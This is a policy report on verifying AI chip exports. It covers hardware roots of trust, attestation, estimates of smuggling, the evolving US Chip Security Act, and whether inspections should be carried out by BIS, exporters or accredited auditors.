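Caliptra extends this openness to part of the chip, with a design for a root of trust that other companies can build into their own processors. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, describes how it works. The project publishes a specification, the firmware and the code that describes the circuit's logic, and anyone can contribute, attend meetings or use the design. The four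 founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so no single company can impose a change or block one. Because some of them compete, each has a reason to look for weaknesses that another might introduce, though customers and foreign governments have no vote of their own.

Caliptra gives a chip its identity and measures the firmware the chip starts with. The second version of the CHIPS Alliance specification added protection for firmware updates and for recovery after a failure. Caliptra works during start-up and upgrades, so it should not noticeably slow the chip's normal computations, and it does not monitor them.

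Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, according to CHIPS Alliance. Axiado, a smaller company, has built it into a control chip for data centres. Based on conversations with engineers at a 2022 industry conference, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they buy. If they do, many suppliers will have to adopt it. Nvidia helped found the project, but that does not by itself mean that its GPUs contain the design.

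A customer who has read all of Caliptra's code still has to trust the factory. CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the code unmodified, but its specification doesn't cover integrating the code into silicon. The company making the chip could alter the Caliptra block by accident or on purpose. There is no known way to image a whole advanced chip without destroying it, so the customer can't confirm that the delivered silicon matches the published design. Caliptra also covers only a small part of the processor, and a backdoor could be in the rest of it.

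### Asking another company to check

Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can report on an Nvidia GPU, but in the standard arrangement it relies on Nvidia's check instead of making an independent one. Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, confirms that the reply carries a valid signature and includes the reply in its own report. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no report.

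The customer gets one signed record covering both the CPU and the GPU, which is useful because the GPU's confidential computing depends on the CPU. But Intel's signature on the record does not mean that Intel has independently assessed the GPU. Even the local verifier relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status.

A more independent verifier would need to produce its own reference values. It could read Nvidia's firmware source code, compile it and measure the result. Nvidia would have to share that code, at least in confidence, and the customer would have to trust the verifier to read it competently. The verifier would still depend on Nvidia's certificates to know that the chip was genuine.

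### Splitting the keys

Nvidia could also share control of its signing keys. In a threshold signature scheme, *n* parties each hold a share of a key, and any *t* of them can sign together, but fewer cannot. It takes *t* dishonest parties to sign a false statement, and *n* − *t* + 1 parties can block a signature by refusing to take part.

With three holders and a threshold of two, Nvidia could not sign alone, but any two holders could collude. Raising the threshold to three would prevent that, but then any one holder could delay an urgent security fix. Who the holders are matters as much as how many must sign. Each Clipper Chip key was split between two US government agencies, which did little to reassure anyone who distrusted the US government. Chinese customers would have the same problem if Nvidia shared its keys only with a US regulator.

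Each key holder would also have to understand what it was signing. A foreign regulator that could not inspect the firmware would have to sign it on trust. Splitting Nvidia's signing keys would not protect the separate secret key inside each chip, because whoever runs the factory process that installs those keys might be able to keep copies.

### When the owner is the adversary

These remedies mostly limit what the chip maker can do, but a regulator or foreign government may need to worry about the chip's owner instead. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial secure processors. Attestation alone is therefore weak evidence when the owner is determined to defeat it, since the owner may keep the chip in its own building for years and hire experts to work on it.

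The system is still useful against an owner with less skill or less to gain. If every chip has its own key and the attack has to be repeated on each one, faking replies for thousands of chips is much harder than for one. A flaw shared by a whole generation of chips would remove much of that protection. A verifier facing a determined owner would need evidence that does not depend on the chip's secrets, such as an inspectors' on-site count of the machines.

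## What should governments require, and what has the US Congress proposed?

A chip maker can ask its own customers to accept monitoring, but only a government can make verification a condition of exporting any company's chips. The leading US proposal to do so is the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced in May 2025. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and private companies would do most of the verifying. Supporters argue that existing export controls have let too many chips through.

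### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 466,000 AI chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these chips were more powerful than an H100, so Epoch also expresses the total as 660,000 "H100-equivalents", roughly a third of China's AI compute. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, which implied about 378,000 actual chips.

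Epoch estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. For the first, it collected indictments and news reports, which allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted. It reduced that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to include undetected cases. Its central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, which means multiplying by four. If only a tenth were detected, the multiplier would be ten.

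The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. The central estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents from the first method and 700,000 from the second. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips.

Two unproven cases account for about five-sixths of the chips allegedly smuggled. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, an American server maker, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the servers' value at $2.5 billion. According to Epoch, prosecutors say the front company that ordered the servers had nowhere to store or use so many.

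The other case is Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs up to November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Under Epoch's model, it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Counting only documented shipments gives far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, used trade and corporate data to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Such records are good evidence that smuggling happens but a poor guide to its scale, because competent smugglers mislabel the goods. The true number of smuggled chips is uncertain by a factor of about five. Even Epoch's low figure is roughly twice the number of GPUs that Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026.

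### From one technology to a menu

The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee added alternatives, accepting on-site audits and company certifications as well as pings. But an August amendment, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), still required each chip to have a mechanism that permits location verification, though it allowed a year to introduce it.

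The House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted the broader approach on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the effort more urgent. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill.

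| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Exporters and other licence holders | Exporters | Exporters and chip designers; companies that only fabricate chips are exempt |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably show whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow |
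| What counts | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Audits, company attestations, pings or another mechanism Commerce accepts | The same |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with draft rules after 270 days |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
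| Kill switches | No provision | Not required, in the wording supporters quote | Not required |

The reporting duty changed more than any other part. Under the May 2025 bill, exporters had to report only what they learned, so a company that never looked into its customers would have had little to report. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after the company had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If Commerce had chosen pings as the mechanism, a server that a front company never plugged in would eventually have triggered a report. The June amendment lets Commerce omit the reporting duty.

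A strict duty could also produce many false alarms, because honest owners will often fail a timing check. Commerce would have to decide how long a company may investigate before it reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would add enough work at BIS for the equivalent of ten full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031.

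Under the June wording, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). This is weaker than some supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but a chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

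The May 2025 bill had no such provision. It directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or disabling them. China's internet regulator therefore had some reason to think, when it summoned Nvidia two months later, that American lawmakers were interested in more than tracking chips' location. The June amendment does not mention this study, and it says Commerce need not require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware.

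Other changes in June would give Commerce more discretion. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the rules if it found that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left it no other way to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver. Commerce could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs from companies throughout the supply chain. The May 2025 bill also allowed such a record, but Commerce could demand the information only from licence holders.

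Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory and that the deadlines are too long. If the June version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved ones until about the end of 2030. The original deadline would have made the first mechanisms compulsory about six months earlier. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. At that rate, the six-month delay would let them move about 140,000 more. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that smuggling continues at the same rate and that the mechanisms would stop all of it.

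### Where the bill stands

House Republicans released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which also reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. As of 9 December it was not yet law.

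The wording may have changed again since June. The effect on exporters depends largely on whether the final version requires reports of failed checks and how easily Commerce can waive the requirements.

One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Epoch thinks tighter controls in the past increased the incentive to smuggle, so passing this bill would probably make location checks more important.

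Adding a measure to a defence bill does not guarantee that it will pass. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's package. When lawmakers moved to add the three bills in July 2026, China also objected, calling US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

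The Business Times attributes the renewed momentum to a Senate hearing in early December, where lawmakers asked Jensen Huang whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. Huang, whom Nvidia has rehired since his resignation, said he had not believed that Megaspeed was helping to divert chips. A federal indictment alleges that it was, which Megaspeed denies.

Whatever Huang knew, the Megaspeed case bears on whether a seller can police its customers. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and counted far fewer GPUs than Megaspeed had reportedly imported, but the count did not show where the rest were. Under the March text, if Commerce had chosen audits as the mechanism, unexplained gaps like this would have to be reported to BIS, which can investigate and impose penalties.

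### What Commerce can already require

The US Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence without a new law. Since January 2026, exporters seeking case-by-case approval to sell certain AI chips to China or Macau have had to certify that they meet a list of conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November, the department issued another rule, which restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

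The Chip Security Act would oblige Commerce to require verification for chips exported to any foreign country, including allies. A later administration could not simply drop this requirement, although it could use the waiver. Chips already in foreign data centres might never need a mechanism if they stay where they are, because in the June version the main duty arises when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country. Commerce could still try to verify the location of those chips by other means.

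### Could the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

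Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter, but it fits Nvidia's work on delay-based checks. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also supports the idea of adding such checks through a firmware update. Such an update would still leave out many older chips. The association's objection hardly applies to on-site audits, which the March version also accepts, because they are not new and have been tested.

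Some of the bill's supporters also have money at stake. GeoComply, a location-verification company, co-issued a paper in February 2026 urging Congress to pass the bill, and it could gain customers if Commerce required such technology. That is a reason to discount its assurances that existing technology is good enough, just as the association's members have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. A public trial on several thousand chips, with a team trying to cheat, would be better evidence than either side's claims.

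*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, also objects that the mechanisms could open new ways to attack chips and that location checks might not work at scale. The security risk is real for any firmware update, but it's a weaker objection to an audit. The June amendment says Commerce need not require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but Commerce would be the judge of that. Location checks that miss some smugglers may still be worth having if they make smuggling slower and more expensive.

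Buyers might also turn to foreign competitors, a concern that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also raises. Foster, a sponsor of the current bill, could add to that concern with a stricter bill he is planning. It would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before the chip could connect. This is much closer to a kill switch than having the chip respond to a ping, and the plan gives foreign buyers a reason to doubt that Washington will stop at location checks.

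### Should the law name a technology or set an outcome?

The May 2025 bill required every exported chip to have location verification. The later versions instead required reliable evidence of whether a chip has gone somewhere it isn't legally allowed, and let the Commerce Department decide how companies provide it.

A rule that requires an outcome, rather than a particular mechanism, lets verification vary with the chip and the customer. Pings do not work for machines on isolated networks or in warehouses, but an inspector can count those machines. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Germany might need only good inventory records, while a new reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might need pings and visits. If someone defeats one mechanism, the Commerce Department can switch to another without asking Congress to amend the law.

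Someone has to decide what "reliable" means. The June amendment requires "significant confidence" when Commerce approves a mechanism outside the listed ones, but sets no numerical threshold. Companies will prefer the cheapest method that passes, and two of the listed options could be very weak if Commerce is lenient.

The company attestation can amount to an owner vouching for its own chips. The June version limits this by requiring Commerce to find that the company keeps secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. That condition would probably exclude a server maker that has already sold the machines. But the preference for companies headquartered in the US offers limited reassurance, because a co-founder of an American company is accused of running one of the largest smuggling schemes.

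The other is the "periodic" audit. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and that nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. Epoch cites a broker, known as William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. A visit shows where the chips are that day, but the owner can move them afterwards.

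A law that names a specific technology avoids some of these problems. Regulators can easily tell whether a chip has the required function, and smugglers cannot seek out an exporter that has chosen a weaker method. But a law that relied on pings alone would do little about chips that never go online.

An outcome rule would be harder to weaken if Commerce attached numbers to it. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and the rule requires a 95% chance of noticing if 5% of them are missing. An auditor who asks to see *n* chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 0.95^*n* chance of missing the problem, which falls just below 5% with 59 chips. For this to work, the auditor must choose the sample and the owner must have no time to bring in chips from elsewhere. For pings, the equivalent numbers would be how far a chip might be from its declared site and how many days it may go without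 responding before the company must tell BIS.

Such a rule would combine the flexibility of the later versions with the clarity of the first. Congress could let Commerce choose the numbers but require it to publish them and test each approved mechanism against them. Restoring mandatory reporting would matter at least as much, because even an accurate check achieves little if nobody outside the company hears about a failure.

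Governments could also reward verification instead of requiring it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lighter export restrictions for chips with security features, to encourage designers to develop them. Both the May 2025 bill and the June amendment call for Commerce to recommend similar flexibility. Rewarding designers could put these features in smugglers' chips too, because a front company would buy the same chip as everyone else, whereas it could decline an optional service for customers. This would work only if the owner could not turn the feature off, or if doing so raised an alarm.

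The cost to industry of any of these choices is still unclear. The Congressional Budget Office judged that private companies would spend less than $214 million a year to comply with the March version's mandate, but that covers only the cost of providing information on request. The office left out the cost of the mechanisms because US law does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

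### A rule about location

A chip can satisfy every version of the bill while training a model for anyone, because a location check does not show who is renting the chip. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad because US rules generally allow such rentals, with restrictions on certain uses and customers. Lawmakers introduced a separate bill on rented chips, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026 (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

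The May 2025 bill called for Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would examine what chips compute. The June amendment no longer mentions them, though Commerce could still study other ways to prevent unauthorised use. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI developers train their models.

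## Who should do the checking: the regulator, the exporter or an independent auditor?

Whatever mechanism the Commerce Department requires, someone has to visit data centres, examine records and follow up on missing chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald consider giving this job to BIS, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No such auditors exist yet, because BIS has no system for accrediting them.

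### Ten mechanisms and who could run them

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten mechanisms that could be in place within about a year, and rate each on three scales.

The maturity scale has three levels: "established" for mechanisms that export controls or other verification systems already use, "relatively established" for those that need some adaptation, and "novel". The effectiveness scale covers three kinds of opponent: well-resourced groups linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers that exist to resell chips illegally. All three would find a "high" mechanism difficult to evade. A sophisticated opponent could get round a "medium" one, and a moderately resourced opponent could defeat a "low" one alone. The third scale, intrusiveness, measures how much access the checker needs to a company's buildings, systems or confidential records.

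| Mechanism | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | BIS, exporter or auditor |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | BIS or auditor |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | BIS or auditor |
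| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | BIS or auditor |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | BIS or auditor picks the chips; US government offices receive them |
| Pings | Novel | High | Not invasive | Chip makers build the system; exporters or owners start the checks when BIS asks |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive | Exporter or auditor |
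| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive | Auditor, with BIS reviewing |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Auditor |
| Audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor |

The ratings are based on judgement, not tests, and "high" seems generous for pings. If a state-linked group could tamper with the timing or the landmark servers, pings would be "medium" by Avellar and Grunewald's definition.

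The exporter mostly reviews paperwork, which is easy to check but also easy to forge. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are statements customers make about themselves, and a customer planning to divert chips will not admit it. Inspecting the chips themselves gives better evidence, and Avellar and Grunewald leave that to BIS or an auditor.

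### Visiting, filming and recalling chips

An on-site inspection, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, has four steps:

1. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.
2. At the site, the inspectors check those people's credentials. They then compare the number of chips, and the serial numbers of a random sample, with the records.
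3. They photograph the equipment, recording the time and place, and save the matching inventory entries.
4. They report what they checked, list any discrepancies and recommend whether to investigate further.

The second step needs an accurate list of the chips that should be at a site. BIS can work out from licence applications and export filings how many chips a customer has received, but not how many should be at a given site today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. Data centres in its Validated End User programme, which is for buyers that BIS has vetted in advance, must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to other owners.

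In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular rack or find a chip with a certain serial number. Unpredictable requests make it hard to pass off an old recording as live, though software that generates fake video in real time is a growing threat. The video also doesn't show which country the racks are in. Avellar and Grunewald want the camera to attach signed location data, but this would be easy to fake if it came from GPS.

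With random return requests, the owner sends the chip to the inspector. BIS would first need a central registry of chips and their owners. BIS or an auditor would then pick serial numbers at random, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. A smuggler who had already sold the chip to someone in China would struggle to get it back in time, although one who still controlled it might be able to fly it back.

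Avellar and Grunewald argue that these return requests would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. But the amount of extra work depends on how confident BIS wants to be about each site. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 5% of the site's chips are missing, BIS would have to recall 59, so a single round of requests would more than double the number of chips staff remove that year. Return requests are therefore better suited to checking a few chips from each of many owners than to checking one owner thoroughly.

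### What replica servers can hide

The Super Micro indictment describes how smugglers might deceive an inspector who only looks at the servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants sent real servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas where a Southeast Asian customer was supposedly storing the real ones. They put some of the replicas in a rented warehouse for an audit that Super Micro carried out in August 2025.

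Prosecutors say the conspirators reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the inspection to December 2025. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

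None of this has been proved in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the people involved deceived the company.

Counting boxes and reading stickers might not expose such a scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering with the labels. They also suggest a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity through attestation. The inspector would pick a server at random, have it switched on, send its GPUs a nonce and compare the identity in the signed reply with the sales records. A replica could not produce a valid reply because it has no secret key to sign with.

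A replica could still pass the check by relaying the nonce over the internet to the real chip in China and returning the signed reply. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network first. Timing the reply would also help, because one relayed from China would arrive late.

The test takes longer than reading a label, but testing a few servers may be enough to expose a large fraud. If half the servers in a building are replicas, an inspector who tests five at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one. Boxed servers in a warehouse are harder to test, because the building may not have the power or cooling to run them. If they can't be tested, the inspector should ask why the customer has left such expensive machines in boxes.

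Even a perfect inspection can only confirm where chips are on the day of the visit. A paper co-issued by GeoComply, a location-verification company, cites a report by The Information that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek used thousands of restricted Blackwell chips. Smugglers had reportedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited until server makers had inspected them, then dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. Repeat visits at unpredictable times would make this riskier for smugglers, as would pinging the servers between visits, since a dismantled server stops replying.

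### Are inspections worth their cost?

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study he did with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip electronically: GPS, the networks it connects to, and pings. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

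CSET's assessment of mail-in inspection is lower than Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for return requests, which are a kind of mail-in inspection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could move a chip's identifier to another chip or send in a replica. A signed reply would also help against these tricks, if the embassy had a machine to run the chip in. It would not stop a smuggler from retrieving the right chip in time to send it in, so CSET's lower assessment seems more reasonable for an owner that still controls its diverted chips.

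CSET also compared physical inspections with pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Such a consistent result suggests that the advantage of pings doesn't depend on one favorable assumption. But all the scenarios share the same basic model, so running millions of them can't correct for anything the model leaves out.

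Estimates from IAPS researchers are less one-sided. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that monitoring a million AI chips would take about 70 inspections a month and cost about $2.5 million a year. If inspectors visited larger sites more often, they would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. IAPS puts the running cost of a landmark network at $2.5–12.5 million a year. On those figures, inspecting a million chips would cost no more than pinging them, but inspections would lose this advantage as the number of chips grew.

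The estimate for inspections may be too low. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so $2.5 million allows about $3,000 for each, including travel, staff time and a written report. Grunewald treats the total as an upper bound because auditors would find cheaper methods. If each inspection cost $30,000 instead, the annual bill would be about $25 million, twice the top estimate for the landmark network. That would fit CSET's finding better and still be only about 0.05% of the chips' purchase price.

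The number of visits also depends on inspectors noticing when chips are missing, which is what replicas are meant to prevent.

Pings may be the cheaper way to find suspicious chips, but somebody still has to investigate those chips. CSET considers physical inspections a useful supplement to pings, especially for these investigations.

### What can BIS manage itself?

BIS has powers and information that the other candidates lack. It can see licence applications, shipping records and intelligence reports, and it can punish violations. It also doesn't lose a sale when it finds one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the penalties it imposed had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

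But BIS has too few people for routine inspections. Grunewald says the agency conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. One million AI chips would require 840 inspections a year, more than half of that capacity, and ten million would require 8,400.

Kessler said in his testimony that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The administration wanted to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal 2027, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). This was part of a $450 million request for the whole bureau. The House spending bill has the same total, $215 million more than the bureau received in 2026, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee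 Democrats.

Even if Congress provides the money, BIS will need better procedures. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020–2024. Ninety-nine were still open, and BIS had never carried out 23 of them. Its managers learned of this only from the audit. These unfinished checks are more revealing than the tiny share of exports selected for checking, because most of the 9.3 million exports had nothing to do with AI chips.

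The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found similar problems with checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets and inconsistent methods. Of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the central system. When BIS couldn't verify a buyer, it sometimes took nearly two years to put that buyer on its watch list. BIS attributed some of the delays to a heavy workload after the United States tightened sanctions. More staff would help reduce such delays, but a new inspector's findings will still be of little use if nobody acts on them.

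BIS also has trouble making surprise inspections. Its staff notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check, and then arrange the visit with the US embassy. An owner with replicas in storage can use the notice to set them up. A contract could let a private auditor arrive unannounced, though the auditor would still need to comply with local law.

### Should exporters inspect their customers?

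An exporter knows its products, has their serial numbers and can make access a condition of sale. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team raised concerns. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that the team put shipments on hold and began audits as the customer's orders grew. Two defendants, both senior in sales, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. One of them also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the customer had enough data-centre space. If the allegations are true, the main weakness was that people who wanted the sales could interfere with the checks.

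Evidence from another industry suggests that in-house auditors are not always worse than independent ones. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a global clothing brand that monitored working conditions at its suppliers. The brand's own auditors did higher-quality audits and recorded more violations than independent auditors did. This may not hold for chip exporters, because a clothing brand pays the factories it inspects, while an exporter would be inspecting its own customers.

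US law gives exporters a further reason not to inspect too thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. Exporters must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Still, a thorough inspection could make an exporter liable for later sales by giving it knowledge that a superficial one might not. Mandatory inspections to a fixed standard would weaken this incentive, especially if someone other than the exporter carried them out.

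### Hiring an independent auditor

Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain products to hire an accredited auditor. BIS would approve the auditor's plan, receive reports of suspected violations and penalise auditors that didn't carry out their plans. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt buyers from needing a licence if they accepted an audit. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation.

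The main advantage of using independent auditors is that they could hire more inspectors as exports grew, without waiting for Congress to increase the BIS budget. Large inspection companies already have staff in many countries, and specialists could learn to recognise AI servers and run attestation tests. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it, supervising auditors instead of counting chips themselves.

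The auditors' independence would depend on who chooses them. If importers choose, an auditor that often reports violations may lose customers to a more lenient one. Accreditation sets a minimum standard, but auditors could still compete to do the least that BIS will accept. Letting manufacturers act as auditors could also bring back the exporter's conflict of interest, unless BIS barred them from auditing their own customers.

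BIS could avoid much of this by assigning auditors at random from an approved list. Importers would pay a standard fee into a common fund, and only BIS could dismiss an auditor. This would reduce the price competition that Grunewald hopes for. But even if audits cost 0.05% of the price of the chips, having honest auditors matters much more than lowering their fees.

An auditor also needs a reason to work hard. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS can penalise an auditor for not carrying out its plan, but not necessarily for following the plan and being fooled by replicas. Making auditors pay for every diversion they missed would encourage them to look harder, but might also lead them to refuse customers in places where smuggling is common and audits are most useful.

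Less drastically, BIS could repeat a random sample of audits soon afterwards and suspend auditors whose reports were badly wrong. Repeating one in twenty of the 840 annual inspections for a million chips would take 42 visits, which BIS could probably manage.

### Would insurers do better?

Proposals to have private auditors certify AI developers have the same conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risks. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the risk would lose its own money.

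This is harder to apply to chip smuggling. Liability insurance pays when someone suffers harm and makes a claim, but a smuggled chip usually has no identifiable victim who can sue the importer. The nearest equivalent would be a bond, under which an insurer pays the government a fixed sum for every chip the importer can't account for. The sum would have to be large because servers sell for high prices on China's unofficial market.

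A bond would give the insurer a reason to investigate a customer before the chips shipped. The insurer might demand collateral from a newly formed company with no obvious use for thousands of GPUs, or refuse to cover it. This could stop front companies that plan to disappear before paying a fine.

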